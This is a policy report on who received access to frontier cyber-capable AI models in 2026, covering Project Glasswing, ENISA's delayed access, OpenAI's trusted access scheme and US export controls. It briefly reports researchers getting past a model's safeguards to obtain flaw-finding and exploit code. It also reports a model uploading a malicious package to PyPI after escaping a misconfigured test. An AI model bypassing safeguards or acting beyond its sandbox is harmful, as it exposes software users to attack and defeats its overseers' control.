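# Voluntary and binding frameworks for access to frontier AI models: can guidance secure access for downstream users and allies?

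## What is structured access, and what could it mean to require it?

Structured access means letting people use an AI model through a channel its developer controls, subject to conditions on who may use it, for what purposes and with what monitoring. It lies between keeping a model inside the company and publishing it for anyone to download. The idea dates from the early 2020s. It became a matter of public policy in 2026, when leading developers reserved some of their strongest models for organisations they chose and European authorities waited months for access.

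Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model's provider is the company that develops it and decides how to release it. Downstream actors are the hospitals, businesses, security firms and public agencies that depend on the model without controlling it. In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced that it would write a "Blueprint for structured access" to help European downstream actors obtain models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. The Blueprint is planned as guidance, with no new obligations for providers. Whether guidance is enough or a law could do better depends partly on what "access" and "require" mean, and people use each word to mean different things.

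### Why a provider might give a model to some and not to others

The clearest reason for structured access comes from computer security. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the company's testers had found the model could, on request, discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, so no patch exists, and whoever finds it first can either report it or use it to break in.

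The ability to write working attacks improved suddenly. Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same exercise. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. The skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. A provider therefore cannot simply remove the dangerous skill, because attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws. Filters can block some requests, but they also hinder security staff, so Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised a scheme through which professionals could apply for relief from them.

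Early access is valuable to defenders because fixing software flaws is slow. Each finding has to be confirmed and reported before the software's maintainers can write a fix. When Carlini and colleagues published, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, and an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. If everyone received such a model on the same day, defenders would have no head start on attackers, even though their work takes longer. Project Glasswing therefore gave Mythos Preview first to selected firms and software maintainers. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools did, but they worry about the period before then.

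A general argument for favouring defenders already existed, called "differential access". *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out three policies providers can choose from as a model's cyber abilities grow more dangerous: promote access widely, manage it through identity checks and technical controls, or deny it by default to all but a few defenders. Even the strictest policy lets some defenders in, because attackers may steal a model, build their own or use a freely available one slightly behind the frontier, and defenders with nothing comparable become easier targets.

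That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which defenders should get access. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes that providers weigh how much depends on a defender against how safely that defender could handle the tool. A great deal depends on a short-staffed hospital, for example, but it may handle the tool badly. When the provider alone decides, the benefit to defenders becomes "dependent on a vendor's private allocation decisions" (*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, 2026). National borders make selection even harder. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that the abilities that give a government reason to restrict a model are also the ones its allies' defenders will need.

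### From closed models to downloadable weights

Public argument about release often assumes two options, open and closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the pair with a range of six, drawn from systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022:

- **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
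- **Gradual or staged:** the developer opens the system step by step. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
- **Hosted:** users type into a website or app, and the model runs on the developer's machines.
- **Cloud or API:** users' own programs send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API).
- **Downloadable:** users receive the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can run it without the developer.
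- **Fully open:** everything is public, including the training data.

Developers decide separately whether to limit who can use the system. They can restrict a hosted service to approved users, and can try to do the same with a download, though recipients may pass the file on. Making a system more open spreads power and lets outsiders study it, but gives the developer less control over misuse. It is also hard to reverse. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

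The term "structured access" comes from the same period. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observed that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Structured access lets people use the tool without obtaining the information needed to rebuild it. It relies on use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and on modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. GPT-2's staged release does not qualify, because people who downloaded the smaller versions could do as they liked with them. Its successor, GPT-3, qualifies because OpenAI kept it on its own servers, approved users, sorted their proposed uses into permitted, forbidden and case-by-case, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules.

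Structured access is safer than offering a model for download because the developer can cut users off, but this also makes downstream actors dependent on the developer. Shevlane responded to the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers by arguing that the power need not stay with them. Governments could set standards for which capabilities developers should make available, in what form and to whom, and could require a minimum level of access for outside safety researchers. The idea of *requiring* access is therefore as old as the term "structured access". Most later proposals have taken a different approach. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that public bodies take over the sorting of users from developers, but its tiers determine who *may* have a capability, and even users in the top tier could not insist on receiving it.

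By 2024 some researchers were treating access as a governance issue in its own right. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) divided access decisions into which aspect of the model is offered (such as its outputs or weights), the style of access (querying, inspecting or fine-tuning) and which group receives it. They warned that too much access can permanently put a dangerous model into circulation, while too little wastes useful applications, delays safety research and centralises decisions. They call for evidence more than they present it, but their framework is useful here because a demand for "access to Mythos" is incomplete unless it specifies all three parts.

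Permission to use a model can also be worth little in practice. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguished a model's availability from its accessibility, which depends on resources, technical usability and usefulness for the task. Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. With structured access, the provider owns the hardware and charges users for access. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) the model reads and $125 per million it writes, payable once the free credits ran out. A thousand runs over the operating system OpenBSD cost Carlini and colleagues just under $20,000. That sum would be negligible for a large bank but might matter to a small hospital, which would also need someone able to act on the findings.

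### Access for use and access for evaluation

Access for use lets an organisation use a model for its own purposes. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Euronews (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained restricted access through the same programme after intense lobbying by Brussels.

Access for evaluation lets a regulator or an independent tester measure what a model can do and how dangerous it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with providers. The center is part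 of the Department of Commerce, which also administers most American export controls.

Evaluators and defenders need different kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels for evaluators. With black-box access, the lowest level, the evaluator sends queries and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model and includes the ability to retrain it. Evaluators also need information about training and safeguards, and enough time before release, which the paper measures in days or weeks. Defenders have little use for a model's internals, and giving regulators white-box access would not fix the software that defenders maintain. Defenders need ordinary answers in large volume for as long as they have software to maintain, and they need them before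 attackers have something similar.

Writers on evaluation also call their arrangements "structured access", which obscures this distinction. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which announced the Blueprint, separates evaluation from use. It plans a European capacity for evaluating the risks of models for 2027. The Blueprint and a planned platform for trying out models on cybersecurity tasks both concern use. Participants in the platform must bring their own access keys, so it will help only organisations that a provider has already admitted.

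### Four kinds of rule

"Requiring access" could refer to several sorts of legal instrument, and a provider could comply fully with some of them while admitting nobody.

A duty to grant access obliges a provider to let someone use or examine its model. The clearest example lies on the evaluation side. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives supervision of general-purpose models to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Under Article 92 the Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, as the summary at the European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out. Providers must comply or face fines, notes Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

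A duty to disclose requires a provider to explain its access decisions but does not restrict what it decides. No law does quite this, though California's SB 53 of 2025 comes closest. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it requires developers of frontier models to publish a report that includes "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use". A provider could meet that requirement without explaining why it accepted one bank and refused another.

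A provider's home government, which has legal power over it, can also require it to withhold access. In 2026 the United States placed export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying a technology to foreigners, on Anthropic's most advanced models. The Department of Commerce later lifted them. While such controls were in force, a provider with a European duty to grant access could not comply with both.

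Finally, guidance is an official statement of what providers or users should do, with no penalty for ignoring it. The Blueprint is guidance. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan, according to The Record.

### How hard is each rule?

The line between binding law and guidance is less sharp than this list suggests. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, place rules between hard and soft law on three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Each can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests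 in the atmosphere is binding and precise but delegates almost nothing. America's Sherman Antitrust Act is binding but vague, and works because courts have spent more than a century interpreting it. The framework was designed for agreements between states, but its model of hard law is national statutes, so it applies easily to rules for companies.

| Rule | Kind | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
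|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | Duty to grant access, for evaluation | High: fines for refusal | Medium: names APIs and source code, leaves the extent to each request | High: the Commission requests, appoints experts and fines; EU courts can review |
| California SB 53, public report | Duty to disclose | High: civil penalties | Low on access: general conditions of use only | High: the state's attorney general enforces through the courts |
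| US export controls on Anthropic's models | Duty to withhold | High while in force | Potentially high: a control must identify what may not go to whom | High, but to the home government's own department |
| The Blueprint | Guidance | None, by express statement | Potentially high: criteria for each type of organisation | Low: coordination, with nobody to rule on a refusal |

Of the examples in the original scheme, the Blueprint most resembles the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which European and North American states made fairly precise commitments on security and human rights but deliberately made none of them legally binding. Such a text can have the same content as a treaty. For this reason, Abbott and colleagues left content and compliance out of their definition. They noted that actors follow rules out of concern for reputation and reciprocity as well as law.

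Precision matters more for the Blueprint than for Article 92. Both the AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, contain vague words. Signatories to the Code promise external evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code does not specify what that means in practice. Still, a regulator can press a provider on the meaning of the Act, and a court can ultimately decide it. Where no such authority exists, Abbott and colleagues observe, those a vague norm is supposed to govern usually end up interpreting it themselves. If the Blueprint tells providers to admit critical infrastructure operators "without undue delay", for example, each provider will decide for itself how long it may take.

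## How did providers decide who got access in 2026?

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. When it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it named eleven outside partners, all American: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also admitted more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had its own trusted access programme, which gave vetted organisations models or capabilities that the public could not use. European authorities spent the spring and summer trying to get into Project Glasswing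 while OpenAI courted them.

### Who got into Project Glasswing

Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for partners with access to the model and gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners could use the model only for defence, according to the technology news site Techzine, and agreed to share what they learned with one another where they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It also suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be better placed to run such work.

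Partners quickly found many flaws. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview discovered a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic reported that by 22 May, it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

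Most of these figures come from Anthropic or from partners using its credits, but outsiders checked some of them. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be high or critical. The model therefore rarely reported a flaw that didn't exist, but it often overstated how serious a flaw was. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

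Repairs went much more slowly. Of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by then, 75 had patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code could move faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So an organisation with its own programmers could gain a good deal from access, and even a weaker model was useful.

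On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they were chosen mainly because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* listed Samsung, the payments network Swift, the Belgian-based settlement house Euroclear and Nato among the recipients, and France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Sweden among the countries.

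The 100-million-person test is sensible if the aim is to protect the most people per user admitted, because one repair to widely used software protects everybody who runs it. It does little for a regional hospital or a town's water company, however badly an attack would hurt them. A rejected applicant also could not easily argue its case, because the announcement did not set out the security requirements in detail or provide a way to contest a refusal. Anthropic thought that 200 organisations were too few, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

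### ENISA waits for Mythos

The EU was not in the first group. In April the UK was already running its own tests of Mythos Preview while European authorities had almost no insight into it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. ENISA began talking to Anthropic that month. *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls*, from the small news site Leodex, reports four or five discussions before a further meeting on 18 June.

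The dispute became public in May. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic had declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, director of the Commission's AI Office, confirmed that her office's talks with Anthropic had not produced access. The same month, 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get the model, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

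Commission officials then went to San Francisco for talks with Anthropic. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) gave 28 May as the planned date, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* places the meeting on 29 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) broke the news on 1 June.

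Anthropic had only offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, but the Financial Times wrote on 2 June that ENISA, like Nato, had "been given access", and some reports in July still treated the matter as settled. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quoted an ENISA source who said that access had "not yet been confirmed", and another source close to the talks who said the priority was to agree on terms. Digital Watch also reported that ENISA had no active access and that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the negotiators also had to settle how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems when European bodies used its model.

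In mid-June, while the talks were still going on, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic switched the models off worldwide until Washington lifted the restriction on 30 June. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that even then, Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, became available again only to approved American organisations.

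On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, but did not have Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. The agreement limited ENISA to defensive use, so it had access as a user of the model rather than as a regulator evaluating it.

Reports of a "three-month" and a "five-month" delay are both right because they count from different dates. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was using Mythos Preview. This was 156 days after the model was announced on 7 April, 101 days after the public learned of an offer, and 72 days after the American restriction ended. ENISA may have started a little before the confirmation, which would slightly shorten all three intervals. The original partners had the model for weeks before 7 April, so ENISA's wait was longer still compared with them.

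### OpenAI's offer to Europe

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, already existed when the argument over Mythos intensified. The company vets security researchers and organisations, and those it accepts can use models with fewer guardrails to find bugs, study malware and analyse how attacks work. On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* (2026) described it as a more permissive version of the company's latest model, for vetted defenders.

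Within days OpenAI offered the EU early access to its cyber security model. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's work with governments, wrote to the Commission about an "OpenAI EU Cyber Action Plan". Cyber Daily's *OpenAI offers EU early access to its cyber security model* (2026) quoted his letter, which said that OpenAI would cooperate with Europe's public bodies and companies by "democratising access to the defensive tools" for trusted users. LaCasse reported that the company had also begun contacting member states, and that Osborne mentioned utilities and other important infrastructure as well as EU institutions. Anthropic had made no offer to the EU at that point, and its later offer was narrower, covering one EU agency and selected companies.

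Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber before Mythos 5, and had also received GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a warning about its cyber abilities, and ENISA had it within about a week.

| Interval | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| From announcing a restricted cyber model to reports of an offer to the EU | 55 days (Mythos Preview, 7 April to 1 June) | 4 days (GPT-5.5-Cyber, 7 to 11 May) |
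| From that offer to ENISA's confirmed use | 101 days (1 June to 10 September) | Start date not public |
| From releasing a later model to ENISA's confirmed use of it | 93 days (Mythos 5, 9 June to 10 September) | About a week (GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September) |

Much of the September coverage contrasted five months for Mythos with one week for Astra, which makes OpenAI look better than it should. ENISA was already using OpenAI's models when Astra came out, so the two sides had presumably settled most of their terms, whereas Mythos 5 was ENISA's first model from Anthropic. It would be fairest to compare how long each company took to turn its first offer into use, but nobody has published the date needed to calculate this for OpenAI. OpenAI was clearly quicker to make an offer.

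### Why did OpenAI move faster?

Differences in how dangerous the models were don't easily explain the gap. The Financial Times described GPT-5.5 as similar in ability to Mythos and available to a larger group of trusted partners. The companies may still have seen the risk differently. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos Preview's capacity to turn flaws into partial exploits and combine them into complete attacks, and gave its skill at writing exploits as a main reason for the restricted release. But OpenAI also thought its models risky enough to vet users, and still approached Brussels almost at once.

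ENISA's readiness explains some of the delay after June. The agency stores a list of unpatched flaws in European infrastructure, which makes it an attractive target. Anthropic required every new Glasswing member to meet its security standard, and it would have been odd to exempt a public body. But ENISA had met OpenAI's conditions for a restricted cyber model by early September at the latest. Either Anthropic's standard was higher or the obstacle was something else, such as the company's reach into EU systems.

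Competition probably mattered too. OpenAI made its offer just after Anthropic had turned down the Parliament, when an offer would earn the most goodwill in Brussels. Anthropic made an offer three weeks later. OpenAI's move may have prompted it, but political pressure was also rising in those weeks, and Anthropic was already preparing an expansion to companies in many countries. It filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, the day before it announced that expansion, so it had commercial reasons to be seen as a global supplier.

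The best evidence that politics influenced access comes from Britain. The UK AI Security Institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, so Anthropic was evidently satisfied with its security. Yet in September the institute, like ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1, according to an insider cited by Techzine. The technology site tbreak reported that Anthropic had limited that version at release to a set of American organisations. Nationality can explain why a trusted British tester lacked the model, but ENISA's shortcomings as a host cannot.

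The US government's influence before June is harder to judge. Trump administration officials examined Mythos's abilities during the rollout, and Anthropic said it had prepared the June expansion in close collaboration with the government. But there was no known ban during the first 55 days, and Anthropic had given a British body access. The wait for an offer seems to have been due mostly to Anthropic's own priorities, and the wait after it mostly to negotiations over terms and US restrictions. The public record doesn't show how much each of those last two factors contributed.

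European officials would add the law to this list. The Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August, and Regnier had said in May that it would then ensure it received access to Mythos "if needed". ENISA got access 39 days after the powers took effect. The Next Web noted that the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. The powers also did not closely match ENISA's request, since they concern access for evaluation and ENISA wanted a defensive tool. Even so, a company facing a regulator with new powers may prefer to settle a related dispute.

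### The case for choosing users

Anthropic's main argument, made on 22 May and again on 2 June, was that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop attackers from misusing such a model. Patching does not remove the danger immediately. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An organisation that takes weeks to install its updates would be exposed throughout.

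Restricting the model was meant to give defenders time, but how much time depended on other companies. On 2 June Anthropic expected many rivals to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, and if the Financial Times was right about that model, it was already in the same class. Defenders kept their head start mainly because OpenAI also reserved its least guarded version for vetted users. Restricting one model would achieve little if another provider published a comparable one without safeguards.

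Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week after saying that adequate safeguards did not yet exist. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with protections that block some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The release made the model's general abilities available everywhere but did not settle who gets its cyber abilities. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, acknowledged that the filter would divert some legitimate work, but it gave no figures for how often.

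Wider access also raises the risk of leaks, because each new organisation has employees, contractors and computer systems that the provider does not control. During the year the press reported unauthorised access to Mythos. Those reports support strict security requirements for recipients, but they also suggest that a short list of users offers limited protection, because Mythos had never been open to the public. The model can also cause trouble without a malicious user. The day before the Commission's confirmation, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. If the developer can misconfigure a test, an agency new to the model can too, so some caution over the EU's "secure access" arrangements was reasonable.

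Limited computing capacity is a plausible third reason to ration a large model, but Anthropic did not rely on it. Its announcements in April, May and June cited misuse as the reason for the restriction. Its later pricing also suggests that computing capacity was not the main constraint. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, 68% less than Mythos Preview, yet the company still admits only vetted organisations. In the spring, computing capacity was less scarce than the capacity of volunteers to repair open-source software.

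By August, Anthropic had found a way to serve more defenders without giving them direct access to Mythos 5. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when a user can steer a model directly. If a security product runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns only a suggested patch or an alert, the customer cannot ask the model for an attack. Claude Security began running its scans on Mythos 5, and Anthropic started working with other security firms to build the model into their products. This arrangement weakens the argument for excluding a poorly secured hospital, which could receive patches without direct access to the model. It is less useful to an agency like ENISA that wants to learn what attackers could do with such a model, because the agency would need to ask questions the product blocks.

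Selective access also benefits the companies commercially. Axios pointed out that it lets them charge for a scarce and powerful product while keeping it from attackers. The profit doesn't make the misuse argument false, but it does mean that an outsider cannot infer from a refusal that the applicant was unsafe, because the provider may have chosen a more profitable customer.

### The complaint of those left out

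European complaints were about information as much as tools. The Next Web reported on 1 June that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states had demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks, governments and infrastructure operators use every day. No European institution could see the findings, although American banks could. *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* (Chandler, 2026) contrasted the EU's exclusion with the early access that Anthropic had given to major US banks and the Pentagon.

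Europeans still received some of the benefit. When Microsoft or Mozilla repairs a flaw, its European users get the update as soon as its American users do. These updates do not protect software that a European bank or ministry wrote for itself, which nobody in Glasswing had reason to scan. European authorities also cannot judge how urgent a flaw is, or which operators to warn first, until somebody else chooses to tell them about it.

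Some European officials did not think the exclusion was an emergency. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament's hearing that companies were already patching successfully with less sophisticated models, and that frontier AI was "not security's doomsday". Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, warned against focusing the whole discussion on Mythos when the EU still had basic protections to put in place. Six of the 27 member states had not yet written NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, into national law. Anthropic's results with Opus 4.7 support de Vries, but they don't show that the stronger Mythos model was unnecessary, since Mozilla found many more flaws with it.

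Another complaint is that the providers themselves choose who gets access. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because access to their models had become a competitive advantage in an industry that used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Lobbying favours those with contacts and spare staff. Most of the businesses and public bodies the Commission wanted to protect could not send people to San Francisco, as the Commission could.

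### What Europeans could use by December 2026

ENISA's agreement covered only ENISA itself. The Commission's September statement appears to be the latest public one about the agreement, but the agency's access may have improved since. In April, Anthropic had promised a scheme for relief from its filters, the Cyber Verification Program, and on 6 October it expanded the program into three tiers. All three include Mythos 5.1 and later models, and existing Glasswing members were to move into the Specialized Access tier. If Anthropic counts ENISA as a member on the same terms as the others, the agency should have gained access to the newer models then.

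European companies have more ways to get access than they had in the spring. They can apply to the verification programme, which since November has also offered Mythos 5.2, or to OpenAI's equivalent. They can buy the public Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with safeguards, and enterprise customers can have Claude Security scan their code with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's product page lists no nationality condition for the vetted version. It also gives no figures for European applicants or admissions, so outsiders cannot tell whether European firms succeed as often as American ones. Still, any security team can now apply, whereas in April access was by Anthropic's invitation.

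Successive releases also made ENISA's access less useful. On Anthropic's test of whether a model can rediscover known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. Claude Opus 5.5, from a tier that Anthropic sells to the public with safeguards, scored 81.3% with those safeguards removed, and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. Mythos 5.1 came out 84 days after Mythos 5, while ENISA took 101 days to get from an offer to confirmed use. An authority that takes that long to negotiate access to a single named version will probably receive a model that its provider has already replaced.

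## What can a provider's home government do to an ally's access?

A provider's home government can end an ally's access in an evening. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Department of Commerce that barred foreigners from its two newest models. The company had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June. Since then the US government has influenced access mainly through requests to companies and a secret voluntary framework, so allies have little basis for predicting what access they will get.

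### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models with advanced cyber abilities, but does not define them exactly. Officials must develop a classified set of tests and a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross it. Because the tests are secret, a foreign government cannot work out for itself whether the order covers a model it wants.

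The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model, and work with the government to select "trusted partners" for early access. The government's preview can last up to 30 days before the model's release to "other trusted partners", who get access before the public. News reports usually describe the preview as the 30 days before public release. Lobbying reportedly cut the preview from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

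The order does not restrict trusted partners to American organisations, but it doesn't mention allies or foreign governments either. It requires CISA, the US cyber defence agency, to "facilitate" access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate, for smaller American operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. No American agency has the same task for similar operators in allied countries. Project Glasswing's selection test had favoured much bigger organisations.

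The framework is voluntary, and the order sets no penalty for developers who stay out. Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The president had little room to go further on his own. Just Security, a legal analysis site, pointed out that a permit system would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned legislators that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join.

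But the clause against licensing applies only to its own section, and another clause preserves every department's existing legal powers, including export control. The order therefore did not rule out Commerce blocking a model by other means.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released the public Fable 5 and the less guarded Mythos 5 on 9 June. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. ChinaTalk, a technology policy newsletter, reported that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had apparently helped trigger the government's response.

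Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign person in any country access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees.

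Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so American customers lost the models too and had the same interest as foreign customers in ending the ban. A future order might spare American customers, because providers vet every organisation that uses a restricted model such as Mythos 5 and could cut off only the foreign ones.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern. The second ground fits the reason given in the letter, which Reuters obtained. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports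 Lutnick's concern that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

The law firm accepted that the models' reported abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but it found no precedent for responding with a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world. Commerce also appeared to be treating a model itself as controlled technology for the first time, whereas earlier rules had dealt with weights or source code.

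For structured access, the most important change in the June letter was that it treated API access as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. On that reading, most structured access lies outside export controls, because API users never receive the model. Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce authority over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that authority.

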